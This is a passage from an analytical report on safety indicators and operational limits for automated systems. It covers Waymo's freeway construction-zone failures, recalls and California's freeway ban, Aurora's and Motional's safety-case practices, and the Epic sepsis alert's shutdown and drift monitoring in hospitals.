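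The meta-SPI for ineffective responses checks for further breaches of the same indicator after the developer has responded, so it can miss a response that only loosens the limit. If the developer raises the snow limit from 1% to 5%, there will be no further breaches, and the response will look like a success. A different meta-SPI could catch this, because it is triggered when a high-level claim fails without warning from any low-level indicator. By then, however, trucks have failed to stop safely. A simple precaution would be to keep reporting the miss rate against the original 1% limit as well as the new one. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tried the meta-SPIs on a real fleet.

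### What developers have published

Outsiders can check little of this. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* assumes that companies have defined processes for choosing their indicators, but it reports no known case of a company making one public.

Aurora describes SPIs more loosely than Koopman and Kane do, as safety metrics that signal potentially elevated risk, although it says they support many claims in its safety case. It gives the example of hard braking, where a single instance may have prevented a crash, so Aurora investigates when the rate rises or departs from historical expectations. It gives no figure for how large a departure has to be to trigger an investigation.

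Comparing current and past rates is a good way to detect change, but it cannot show that the past rate was safe enough. The comparison is also harder to interpret when the ODD grows. At its commercial launch, Aurora planned to run driverless trucks in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. In a February 2026 shareholder letter, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, it reported that the trucks could now drive without a human in rain, fog and heavy wind. If hard braking increased after that, Aurora would need a separate baseline for each set of conditions to tell whether the cause was the weather, the new software or both.

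An outside auditor can see more of a safety case than the public can. In June 2026 the safety company Edge Case announced the results of a three-month review of Aurora's safety case against UL 4600 and other standards. It examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It found the case well structured and actively maintained, but the announcement includes no thresholds. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no influence over its reports.

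The robotaxi company Motional applies its own tailored version of UL 4600. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026), software updates, changes in where the cars operate and findings from safety monitoring can all trigger a review of the safety case. A board of senior managers from across the company approves the safety case, decides whether each release goes ahead and accepts the remaining risk. Aurora has a similar board. Members of both boards have the authority to ground a fleet, but they also answer for their company's commercial results, and Leveson wanted to keep such pressures away from safety decisions.

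## Waymo's freeway service: pauses, recall and a state restriction

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on November 12, 2025. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways that spring, recalled them, changed the software and sent them back. Its recall filings contain dated chronologies, so outsiders can follow these interventions more closely than they can follow Aurora's or Motional's from what those companies have published.

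Work zones were a foreseeable difficulty. Before the launch, Waymo engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that freeway collisions are more severe because of higher speeds, and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo gave only some riders freeway access at first (CBS News, *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways*), but it said it had no limits on which Los Angeles freeway routes the cars could take (FOX 11, *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*). Limiting the number of riders reduces exposure, but it doesn't keep the remaining trips away from roadworks.

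### Thirteen entries in the spring

The chronology comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. On April 11, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. The filing does not give the restriction's dates or locations.

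On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. The pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée that month, told CBS News he thought they were going to die when their car sped up in a construction zone despite the signs and lights.

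The Phoenix events contradicted the assumption that a car would recognize a closed ramp. Because the closures were planned, Waymo had probably also assumed that it would learn of them in time to route its cars elsewhere. In the Bay Area, according to the filing, the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better cone detection would fix only the first problem, since a car could recognize a closed lane and still enter it to avoid another hazard.

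Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Every car runs much the same software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. A committee that meets the following day is too slow to prevent these repeat entries. An automatic rule could route the whole fleet away from a closure as soon as one car had entered it. California already requires something similar for emergencies. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of a message from an emergency official.

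### The recall and the return to service

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The cars had already been off the freeways for almost three weeks, so the recall did not stop any freeway driving. It put the defect on the public record and required Waymo to file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

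Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and began returning cars to freeways on June 25, after a 37-day pause. (Some press accounts, including Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), put the return in July.) The filing NHTSA received on June 17 described the planned changes only in general terms. Waymo supplied the details on July 2, a week after the cars began returning. The company therefore seems to have judged for itself whether it had met its own return condition. Neither version of the filing includes test results for the new software.

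The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles when the software detected a possible construction zone. Both protections depend on this detection, so in Denney and Pai's terms, these barriers can fail together if the software doesn't recognize the zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more when a car had entered one.

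### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September. Between October 1 and November 6, eight more of its cars mishandled closed freeway lanes, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the federal filing (*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive ahead of traffic to hold it back. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

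The same day, Waymo adjusted its cars' scope of operation to make them less likely to enter closed freeway lanes. Three more cars entered coned-off lanes on November 9. Waymo added restrictions on November 10 and 11, and by November 11 it had applied an interim remedy to all 4,488 vehicles, Tiền Phong reported. The remedy keeps the cars off freeways, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. California's order also took effect on November 11, and it is unclear whether the state or Waymo acted first. Both decisions became public on November 17.

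| Events | Assumption that failed | Response | Time to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six entries in Phoenix, April 11 and 19 | Cars recognize a closed ramp | Waymo restricts freeway driving | Committee starts meeting 1 day after the last entry |
| Seven entries in the Bay Area, May 18 | Cars recognize closed lanes and stay out of them | Waymo restricts freeway driving again | 1 day |
| Eight events, October 1 to November 6 | The June update works | Waymo narrows the scope of operation | Up to 36 days after the first event |
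| Three entries, November 9 | The narrower scope keeps cars out of closed lanes | Waymo takes its cars off all freeways | 2 days |
| Events of November 5 and 6 | Cars handle roadworks and police safely | California bars driverless cars from freeways | 5 to 6 days |

Each intervention came after a car had driven, or tried to drive, somewhere it should not have been. That is better than waiting for a collision, but Waymo could have had an earlier signal by counting how often cars recognized a closure late or needed remote help to avoid one. It may do so internally.

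The filing for the new recall is dated November 19. Waymo was still working on the software remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo filed a separate recall on November 19 over a May 8 collision. One of its cars had stopped for a police officer's hand signal, then lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, drove on and hit another vehicle. The software in effect treated an order as expired once the person who gave it was out of view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, almost six months after the crash.

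### Floods and the limits of a narrow restriction

The November 6 restriction was meant to keep cars out of closed lanes while still allowing them on freeways, so it relied on Waymo knowing where the closures were. Poor knowledge of closures was part of the original problem, but this weakness was probably hard to avoid. A ban on all freeways removes far more service, but it requires only a map, so it doesn't depend on the ability that has just failed.

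Waymo's restriction after the April flood in San Antonio has a similar weakness. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The error was in how the car responded to the water it had detected. Waymo imposed the restriction that day through weather controls and map changes, and its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later.

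The weather restriction took effect quickly and left most of the service running. But such a restriction works only if the warning comes before the flooding, and in Atlanta a month later it came too late. A restriction by road type cannot fail this way, because a road's type does not change at short notice. In its reply to the flood recall, NHTSA said Waymo still had to describe a final remedy in an amended report.

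### Inside the ODD with a false assumption

Whether the cars had left their ODD depends on how the ODD is defined. If it includes only open lanes, every car that entered a closed lane was outside it. If it includes freeways with roadworks, the cars were inside it, and the safety argument relied on a false assumption that they would recognize the closure and stay out.

The recall filing supports the latter reading. Waymo described a defect in recognition and priorities, and its remedy was to improve the software. Waymo did not treat freeways with roadworks as places where the cars should never have been. The traffic break on Interstate 280 is an even clearer case, because the freeway was open and the car failed to respond properly to the police.

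Whether closed lanes were outside Waymo's ODD matters legally. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulation *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company seeking a permit to identify the ODD and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. If closed lanes were outside Waymo's ODD, each entry would be evidence against that certification. In its public statements, the DMV instead cited the danger to workers.

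Excluding closed lanes from the ODD would not by itself make anyone safer, because a car has to recognize a closure before it can avoid the lane. A more useful basis for approval is how reliably the car recognizes closures.

### What a California permit specifies

A company applying for a permit must also list the conditions in which its vehicles cannot operate reliably, such as bad weather or certain road features, and describe what the vehicles do when they encounter those conditions. It must describe its safety case and certify that it has a process for keeping its maps current, using reliable public information where appropriate. That information would presumably include notices of planned roadworks.

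Waymo needs approval to add a type of road or an area, or to raise its maximum speed by more than 15 mph. Dropping a type of road is not on the list of changes that require it, so Waymo could leave the freeways without approval. This fits the principle, suggested by the Bhopal accident, that tightening a limit should be easier than loosening one.

These rules date from April 2026, after Waymo had begun its freeway service, and require a company to test for 25,000 miles before such an expansion. If a car entered a closed lane once per million freeway miles (an invented rate), the chance of seeing this at least once in 25,000 miles would be about 2.5%. Testing for that distance may reveal gross faults, but it cannot validate an assumption about work zones.

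The 2026 regulations also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or permitted weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent.

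Companies with a deployment permit regularly report collisions, immobilized vehicles, mileage and certain system failures. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the system-failure category covers cases in which a test driver takes over because of a malfunction. However, a driverless car that enters a closed lane and drives out again without hitting anything seems to fit none of these categories, so the event may not appear in the regular reports. The DMV can demand information about such an event, but only after learning of it from the police, a recall filing or an online video.

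### The "imminent hazard" finding

The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before it restricts a permit. It can act immediately, even if nobody has been hurt, if it finds an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

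The definition contains no number, but it provides a basis for calculating one. Waymo's cars had 11 events in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. At that rate, about ten more would occur during a 37-day investigation, which is as long as the spring pause. Using invented injury rates, if one event in 100 caused a severe injury, the chance of at least one such injury during the investigation would be about 10%. If one in ten did, it would be 65%. A 65% chance is surely a substantial likelihood, and 10% arguably is too when the people at risk are road workers. The calculation also ignores clustering, but a regulator could ask a company for better figures.

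DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman gave "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present as the reason, as quoted in KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department stressed that the November events came despite a prior restriction and after corrective action. Waymo describes its spring pause as voluntary. Recurrence is a sensible trigger because an entry after the June update showed that the company had misjudged the repair, in addition to the software fault that an earlier entry had shown.

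The DMV may also immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. This trigger is clear, since a recall is either open or closed, but it can stop far more driving than the fault affects. The November recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, so on a plain reading the DMV could have stopped the whole California fleet, including on city streets, over a fault that concerns freeways. It chose the narrower restriction instead. The recall trigger could also discourage a company from declaring a recall early.

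To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data on how it has corrected the deficiencies. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, CBS News reported. The department must lift the restriction if the evidence satisfies it. This is stricter than in June because the DMV now decides, rather than Waymo. The DMV has authority only in California, and the pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin is Waymo's own decision.

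### No published limit

The regulations, the DMV's public statements and the June recall filing don't specify how many entries would require freeway service to stop. The rules also don't define their other standard, "unreasonable risk", as lawyers at Inside Global Tech point out.

The public counts are also hard to interpret without Waymo's freeway mileage, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update helped. There were 13 entries in the 38 days to May 18 and 11 events in the 40 days to November 9, but the fleet and the freeway network had grown in between, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen a good deal. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes the same effect for crashes. It reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while the crash rate per million miles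 was falling.

The share of closures at which a car enters a closed lane is a better indicator here than a rate per mile, because a car can drive a thousand miles without passing any roadworks. Each closure should count once, however many cars enter it, because seven cars misled by the same cones provide little more evidence than one.

A rule built on this indicator might have two limits. After a single entry, software would steer every car away from that stretch of freeway within two minutes. After entries at two separate closures within a month, the cars would leave the freeways until engineers had found the cause. They could return after passing 3,000 closures under supervision without an entry, which would give 95% confidence that the entry rate is below one in 1,000 closures. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it could collect some of this evidence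 during the pause. These figures are invented, and the right ones depend on how dangerous an entry is.

The return condition also has to cover later changes. The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, because no others could use freeways without a driver. The November recall also covers the sixth generation. If sixth-generation cars joined the freeway service between the two recalls, that change was a signpost in Leveson's sense and a reason to repeat the work-zone tests. Press accounts of the filing do not include the generation of the 11 cars.

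### A fleet average and one assumption

Despite these problems, Waymo has a very good crash record. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% (841) fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reported. An independent study by an institute funded by US insurers found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

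Some passengers who lose their freeway ride will travel with a human driver instead, and human drivers can hit road workers too. If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers were as large on freeways as in the city, the ban might cause more injuries than it prevented. The "imminent hazard" test does not include this comparison.

But the 82% figure comes from Waymo's comparison of its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, and Auto.cz notes that this comparison excludes freeways. The figure is therefore not direct evidence that Waymo has this advantage on freeways, where California intervened.

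Including freeways would not solve the problem, because a rare fault barely changes an average over so many miles. The rates in Auto.cz imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,022 for human drivers. If all 13 entries into construction zones over six weeks in the spring had ended in an injury crash, it would have been a disaster for the freeway service. But Waymo's total would have risen only to 196, and its advantage would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

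Crash data can miss the fault completely. As of May, federal crash records showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, although six cars had driven into closed zones there the month before. Waymo stresses that the 11 events in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries either. That is only weak reassurance, because even if one event in ten led to a collision, there would be about a 31% chance of no collisions in 11 events.

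Waymo told Engadget, for *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, that the November recalls were standard steps as it expands into more complex driving. Its record partly supports this. The company reacted within a day in May and took its cars off freeways nationwide in November, when only California required it. Philip Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, still welcomed the state's action as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", in comments reprinted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He has also argued that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

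The return to service in June is harder to defend than the fault itself, and another Waymo repair also disappointed. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had passed stopped school buses. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update had worked, since most of the violations happened after the company reported deploying it. Both failures could occur even if the fleet's injury rate is low. To judge a repair, a regulator needs to know how many closures or stopped buses the cars have met since the update, and how many they handled correctly.

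## A hospital sepsis alert when the patient population changed

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the software that warned when a patient was developing sepsis, because the pandemic had changed its patient population. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. It can take days to find out whether a sepsis warning was right, whereas it is usually clear within minutes that a driverless car has entered a closed lane. Nobody has published a measurement of how accurate the alert was when the hospital switched it off.

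### The shutdown in April 2020

The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every 15 minutes it scores each patient from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. Michigan's wards received an alert when the score reached 6 (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

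Soon after the first COVID-19 patients arrived, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by the physician Karandeep Singh, turned the alerts off three to four weeks after the first such admission. Nurses' complaints therefore prompted the shutdown, and the published accounts mention no limit that the committee had set beforehand.

Singh and seven co-authors later gave the reason in a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). They called it dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to. In their view, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

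The model is a logistic regression, which gives each measurement a fixed weight. Suppose 10 of every 100 training patients with a certain fever and breathing rate developed sepsis, so the model gives such patients a score of 10. If 100 COVID-19 patients arrive with the same readings and only two develop bacterial sepsis, all 100 still score 10 and trigger alerts. The design assumption is that the same measurements indicate the same risk in new patients as in the training patients.

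The hospital also relied on assumptions about what happens after an alert. Many hospitals' sepsis procedures are meant for bacterial infections. COVID-19, a viral infection, can also cause sepsis, so a correct alert might still prompt the wrong treatment. Even an accurate alert is also of little use if nurses don't have time to respond.

### Alert volumes in 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, tested whether the nurses' reports matched the data. They counted alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's, with a threshold of 6 and a limit of one alert per patient per day. They compared the week beginning 21 days before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week beginning 21 days after it. Patient numbers fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with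 an alert rose from 9.4% to 20.5%.

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but the cause is less certain. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts, a share of 14.4%. Emptier wards can therefore explain less than half of the rise in the share and none of the 410 additional alerts. Those alerts came from sicker patients, from patients whose risk the model overestimated, or from both.

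Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they could not distinguish between these explanations. The letter's account of the failed assumption is plausible, but the alert counts don't establish it.

### A model that was weak before the pandemic

The alert's more basic problem was that it identified sepsis poorly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 Michigan hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis, so an alert less than doubled the estimated risk.

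The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reported a pooled AUC of 0.65. Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

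The evaluation was published in June 2021, 14 months after the shutdown, but its data ended six months before the shutdown. A monitor that compared the model's current performance with its past performance would have detected no problem in 2019.

Michigan later turned the alert back on. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan and three other health systems used the original version for live alerts until they adopted the new one. It does not say when Michigan resumed the alerts or what evidence justified the decision, so the condition for resuming them remains unknown.

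The second version had an AUC of 0.82 at Michigan and up to 0.92 elsewhere, better than the original at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of alerted patients at Michigan had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital can't safely copy another's. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version for live prediction, and more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

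### Why accuracy arrives late

Alert volume is available the same day, but it can rise because more patients have sepsis, in which case the alert is working as intended. It can also stay level while accuracy falls sharply, if the model misses more real cases and raises an equal number of additional false alarms.

Accuracy would settle the question, but someone first has to establish which patients had sepsis, and that takes time. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates such a delay for a model that predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment. The simulated detector gives an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, falls by more than 5%. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alarms came several steps late, with each step representing about 1.7 days. The detector gave no alarm within the simulation's 20 steps when outcomes arrived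 a month late. This is partly because the simulation covers only about 33 days, but Michigan's whole episode, from the first COVID-19 admission to the shutdown, was shorter than that.

Treatment causes a less obvious difficulty. If an alert leads a doctor to prevent the predicted illness, the records show a healthy patient and the alert looks false. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction for the precision of alerts:

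true precision = observed precision − C/a

Here a is the share of patients with an alert, and C is the change the model causes in the overall rate of illness, which is negative if the model helps. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and 180 alerts. Without the model, 60 of the alerted patients and 20 of the others would become ill. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 60 cases, so the records show 30 cases among 180 alerts, a precision of 17%. C is −0.03 and a is 0.18, which gives a true precision of 33%. The observed share of cases caught also falls, from 75% to 60%, although the model has not changed.

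In their simulations, Ansari and colleagues found errors of about 40% in the share of cases caught and 65% in precision. A hospital that relied on the uncorrected figures might switch off a model because treatment prompted by its alerts had prevented cases. Correcting the figures requires an estimate of how many cases treatment prevented, which depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test. A hospital could directly track the rate of illness among patients without an alert, which needs no such correction if the software influences doctors only through its alerts. In the example, 20 of these 820 patients became ill with or without the model.

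For sepsis, the bias can also run in the opposite direction, making a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis from records of organ dysfunction and orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured, although sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new model was introduced.

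### A control limit for the alert rate

Hospitals already use control charts to monitor infections and other aspects of care. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes using them for AI. A control chart plots a quantity over time with limits around its normal range. Ordinary variation, called common-cause variation, should stay inside the limits. A value outside them suggests a special cause, such as a new disease or a new laboratory test. Designers set the limits according to how many false alarms they will accept.

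In the published alert counts, the average weekly share of patients with an alert was 9.0% in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. The upper limit is commonly set three standard deviations above the mean, which would be 10.3% in this example.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight earlier weeks | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
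| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

The share crosses the limit in the week beginning on day 7, so staff would have known by day 14, at least a week before Michigan acted. The raw number of alerts fell slightly that week because the wards were emptying. The same calculation for the raw count gives a limit of 1,047 alerts a day. The hospitals came just under that limit the following week and crossed it the week after. Adjusting for the number of patients matters here as much as adjusting for mileage does for Waymo.

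If the limits were exact and the weekly values followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations would produce a false alarm about one week in 740. With only eight weeks of history, the standard deviation is uncertain, and one week in 80 is more realistic. A single hospital would also see more random variation than 24 do together. For a hospital with an average-sized census of about 425 patients, the limit for one day's share would be about 13%, if patients trigger alerts independently. The 24-hospital average passed that level in the week beginning on day 14.

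This type of chart is good at catching large jumps. For small, lasting changes, Feng and colleagues recommend methods such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up successive deviations. If the weekly share rose permanently by 1.5 standard deviations, to 9.7%, the simple chart would take about 15 weeks, on average, to give an alarm. A CUSUM that subtracts half a standard deviation from each week's deviation and gives an alarm when the total reaches five standard deviations would take five or six weeks. Hospitals also have to allow for seasons, because the usual winter rise in influenza could otherwise trigger an alarm every year.

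Crossing the limit should start an investigation, not an automatic shutdown, because the chart doesn't show why the alert rate rose. Doctors could investigate quickly by reviewing a sample of recent alerts. Under a hypothetical rule, they would read the records of 100 alerted patients and treat five or fewer true cases as evidence that the model has deteriorated. If precision is still 12%, they will wrongly find deterioration only 1.5% of the time. If precision has dropped to 4%, they will detect the drop 79% of the time. The average hospital in the study had 57 alerts a day in the fourth week of the pandemic, so collecting the sample would take two days, although some test results would take longer.

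The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* gives a suitable structure for the responses. Crossing a soft limit warns staff that they may soon have to take over, and a hard limit is one the AI must never exceed. For a sepsis alert, the soft limit could be the control limit, and the hard limit could be the number of alerts each nurse can handle. Under the guidance, hospitals should also define the AI's state after a handover and the criteria for using it again, both of which are missing from the published accounts of the Michigan shutdown.

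### Drift detectors and retraining

Some newer methods compare many measurements at once and don't need diagnoses. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to train a model that predicts death within two weeks. They evaluated several combinations of data reduction and statistical tests on artificial shifts. The best combination compared the model's predictions for recent patients with those for earlier ones.

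The detector found no shift when it treated the pandemic as a single period. With a 14-day rolling window, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that averaged over several months could have missed the shift.

Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, and this seemingly important change caused no detectable shift. But changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests did cause shifts, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A list of planned equipment changes would have drawn attention to the troponin test and probably missed the changes in ordering.

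Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, which significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. They tuned the window, the statistical threshold and other settings on past data, so a live system might perform worse.

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) attach a response to each limit. Their sepsis demonstration rejects a retrained model if it catches less than 65% of cases. A model that passes this test still goes to clinical review if it catches less than 66%, or if its result is more than 1.5 percentage points below the original reference of 72.3%. A separate drift score runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.9 contributes to an alarm about the model already in use. Afdideh and colleagues describe all these thresholds as illustrative and say that real ones need a hazard analysis.

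They also tested the drift score on real differences between two hospitals, using 100 batches of patients from each. With a limit of 0.3, it detected every batch of 500 or more from the second hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. With only 100 batches, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. The average hospital in the alert study had about 425 patients, so it would have to wait for new admissions to fill a batch of 500.

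The score compares only the distribution of measurements, so it is not designed to detect a change in what those measurements mean, which is the failure Singh and his co-authors described at Michigan. COVID-19 changed both the distribution and the meaning, so such a detector might well have caught it. A disease that changed the risk associated with the measurements without changing their distribution could go undetected.

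A patient population can also change without making a model perform worse. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes control charts for a model that predicts blood culture results. The share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its control limits, but the model's performance stayed within its own. Switching the model off because its patients had changed would have been a mistake.

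Retraining on a fixed schedule avoids the need for a trigger. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers six years of emergency patients. The average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with half-yearly retraining and 0.892 with quarterly retraining, so quarterly retraining brought no benefit over half-yearly. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* similarly reports equal performance from weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining.

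The choice of indicator mattered more. In the six-year simulation, the unretrained model's AUC was higher than the 0.860 in its training data, so a monitor that used only AUC would not have detected a problem. But the average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it stays the same even if every risk estimate is twice as high as it should be. A sepsis alert with a fixed threshold depends on the estimates themselves, so its indicators need to include calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates.

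### What regulators require

Michigan's committee acted on its own authority. For AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes in advance the changes the manufacturer may make and the criteria each must meet. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, changes within it need no new submission. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the current guidance dates from August 2025 and is not binding.

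Such a plan could let a manufacturer retrain a sepsis model for new patients without a long delay. The plan covers changes to the model, but not when a hospital should stop using the model. The FDA's database of adverse events is of little help in deciding that, because a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger further assessment and how to respond. The request created no new obligations. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* criticizes US and European regulators for encouraging monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline in performance.

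The EU's AI Act is more explicit about when to stop using a system. If a hospital has reason to think that a high-risk AI system may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act doesn't define "reason to think" numerically, so a hospital still has to set its own limits. The provider must monitor the system throughout its life and must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it does not comply with the Act. Providers must also report serious incidents, although existing device law still governs most of this reporting for medical devices.

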